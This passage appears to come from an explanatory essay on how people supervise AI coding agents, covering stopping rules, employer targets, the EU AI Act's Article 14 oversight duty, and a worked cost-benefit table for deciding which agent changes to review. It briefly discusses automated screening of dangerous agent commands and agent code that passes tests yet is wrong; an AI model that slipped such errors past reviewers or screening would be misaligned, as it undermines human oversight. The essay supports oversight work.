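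Before leaving a session, a user can also write a line about the next step. Leroy and Glomb found that a brief plan for resuming an interrupted task helped people concentrate on the task that interrupted it. Their participants didn't supervise agents, but this is one of the few personal measures with experimental support, and it takes less than a minute.

Ruth has to choose her stopping time before the evening begins, because an agent always offers a next step. She could start no sessions after nine and stop at ten even if one is still running. Letting a well-isolated agent work overnight might remove her reason to stay up, or she might wake at five to check what it has done. No study appears to have tested stopping rules for agent users.

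Employers can make these habits easier by not ranking people on tokens or lines of code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend replacing targets that reward volume with rewards for careful oversight. They also recommend that the person who approves the work not be the person who benefits from its approval. Human review became less common at the company that set out to double its pull requests, but without a similar company that set no target, it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the target. Employers who drop token targets may lose a way to encourage learning, but they could still give people time to experiment.

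### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

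Requiring overseers to be aware of risks is a modest standard. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, those who knew of agent incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated for safety, such as lifts.

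Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, and writing ordinary software isn't on the list. Ruth's agents fall outside it even when a mistake could cost her shop thousands of dollars. An agent meant to rank job applicants would normally be covered. If she used a coding agent to build a program for ranking applicants, the duty would apply to the program but normally not to the agent that wrote it.

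### Five sessions and half an hour

Ruth has five sessions waiting and 30 minutes before she stops work. Her time is worth $60 an hour. She compares the cost of each check with the loss it should prevent, which is the chance of an error (p) times the chance of catching it (d) times the damage it would cause (L).

The payment fix and the refund button have passed their tests, but either could still be wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counts 6,973 changes to Django, a framework for building websites, that passed their tests. A further assessment rejected 1,162 of them, or 16.7%. The rate at Ruth's shop may be different, but she has no better figure, so she uses 17%. The other numbers are her own estimates.

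| Work to check | p | d | L | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fix, six lines | 17% | 90% | $1,000 | $153 | $2 |
| Command that alters the customer database | 0.1% | 70% | $100,000 | $70 | $5 |
| Refund button, 640 lines | 17% | 60% | $2,000 | $204 | $40 |
| Script for renaming photos | 2% | 70% | $200 | $2.80 | $5 |
| Trial invoice layouts | 30% | 80% | $10 | $2.40 | $10 |

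She should skip the photo script and the layouts, even though the layouts are the most likely to contain an error. The other three checks are worth doing, but they would take 47 minutes and she has 30. She reads the payment fix and the database command, which takes seven minutes, and leaves the 40-minute refund review for the morning. The button can't do any damage until it goes live, so delaying the release is better than rushing the review.

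Her estimates can be rough, since the refund review is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above 3.3%. The database command is also worth reading in auto mode. If screening stops 83% of bad commands, her own check saves about $12 instead of $70, which is still more than the $5 it costs. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Before she closes the laptop, Ruth writes down which orders customers should be able to cancel. If this raises her chance of catching an error in the refund button from 60% to 80%, that minute of writing is worth $68.
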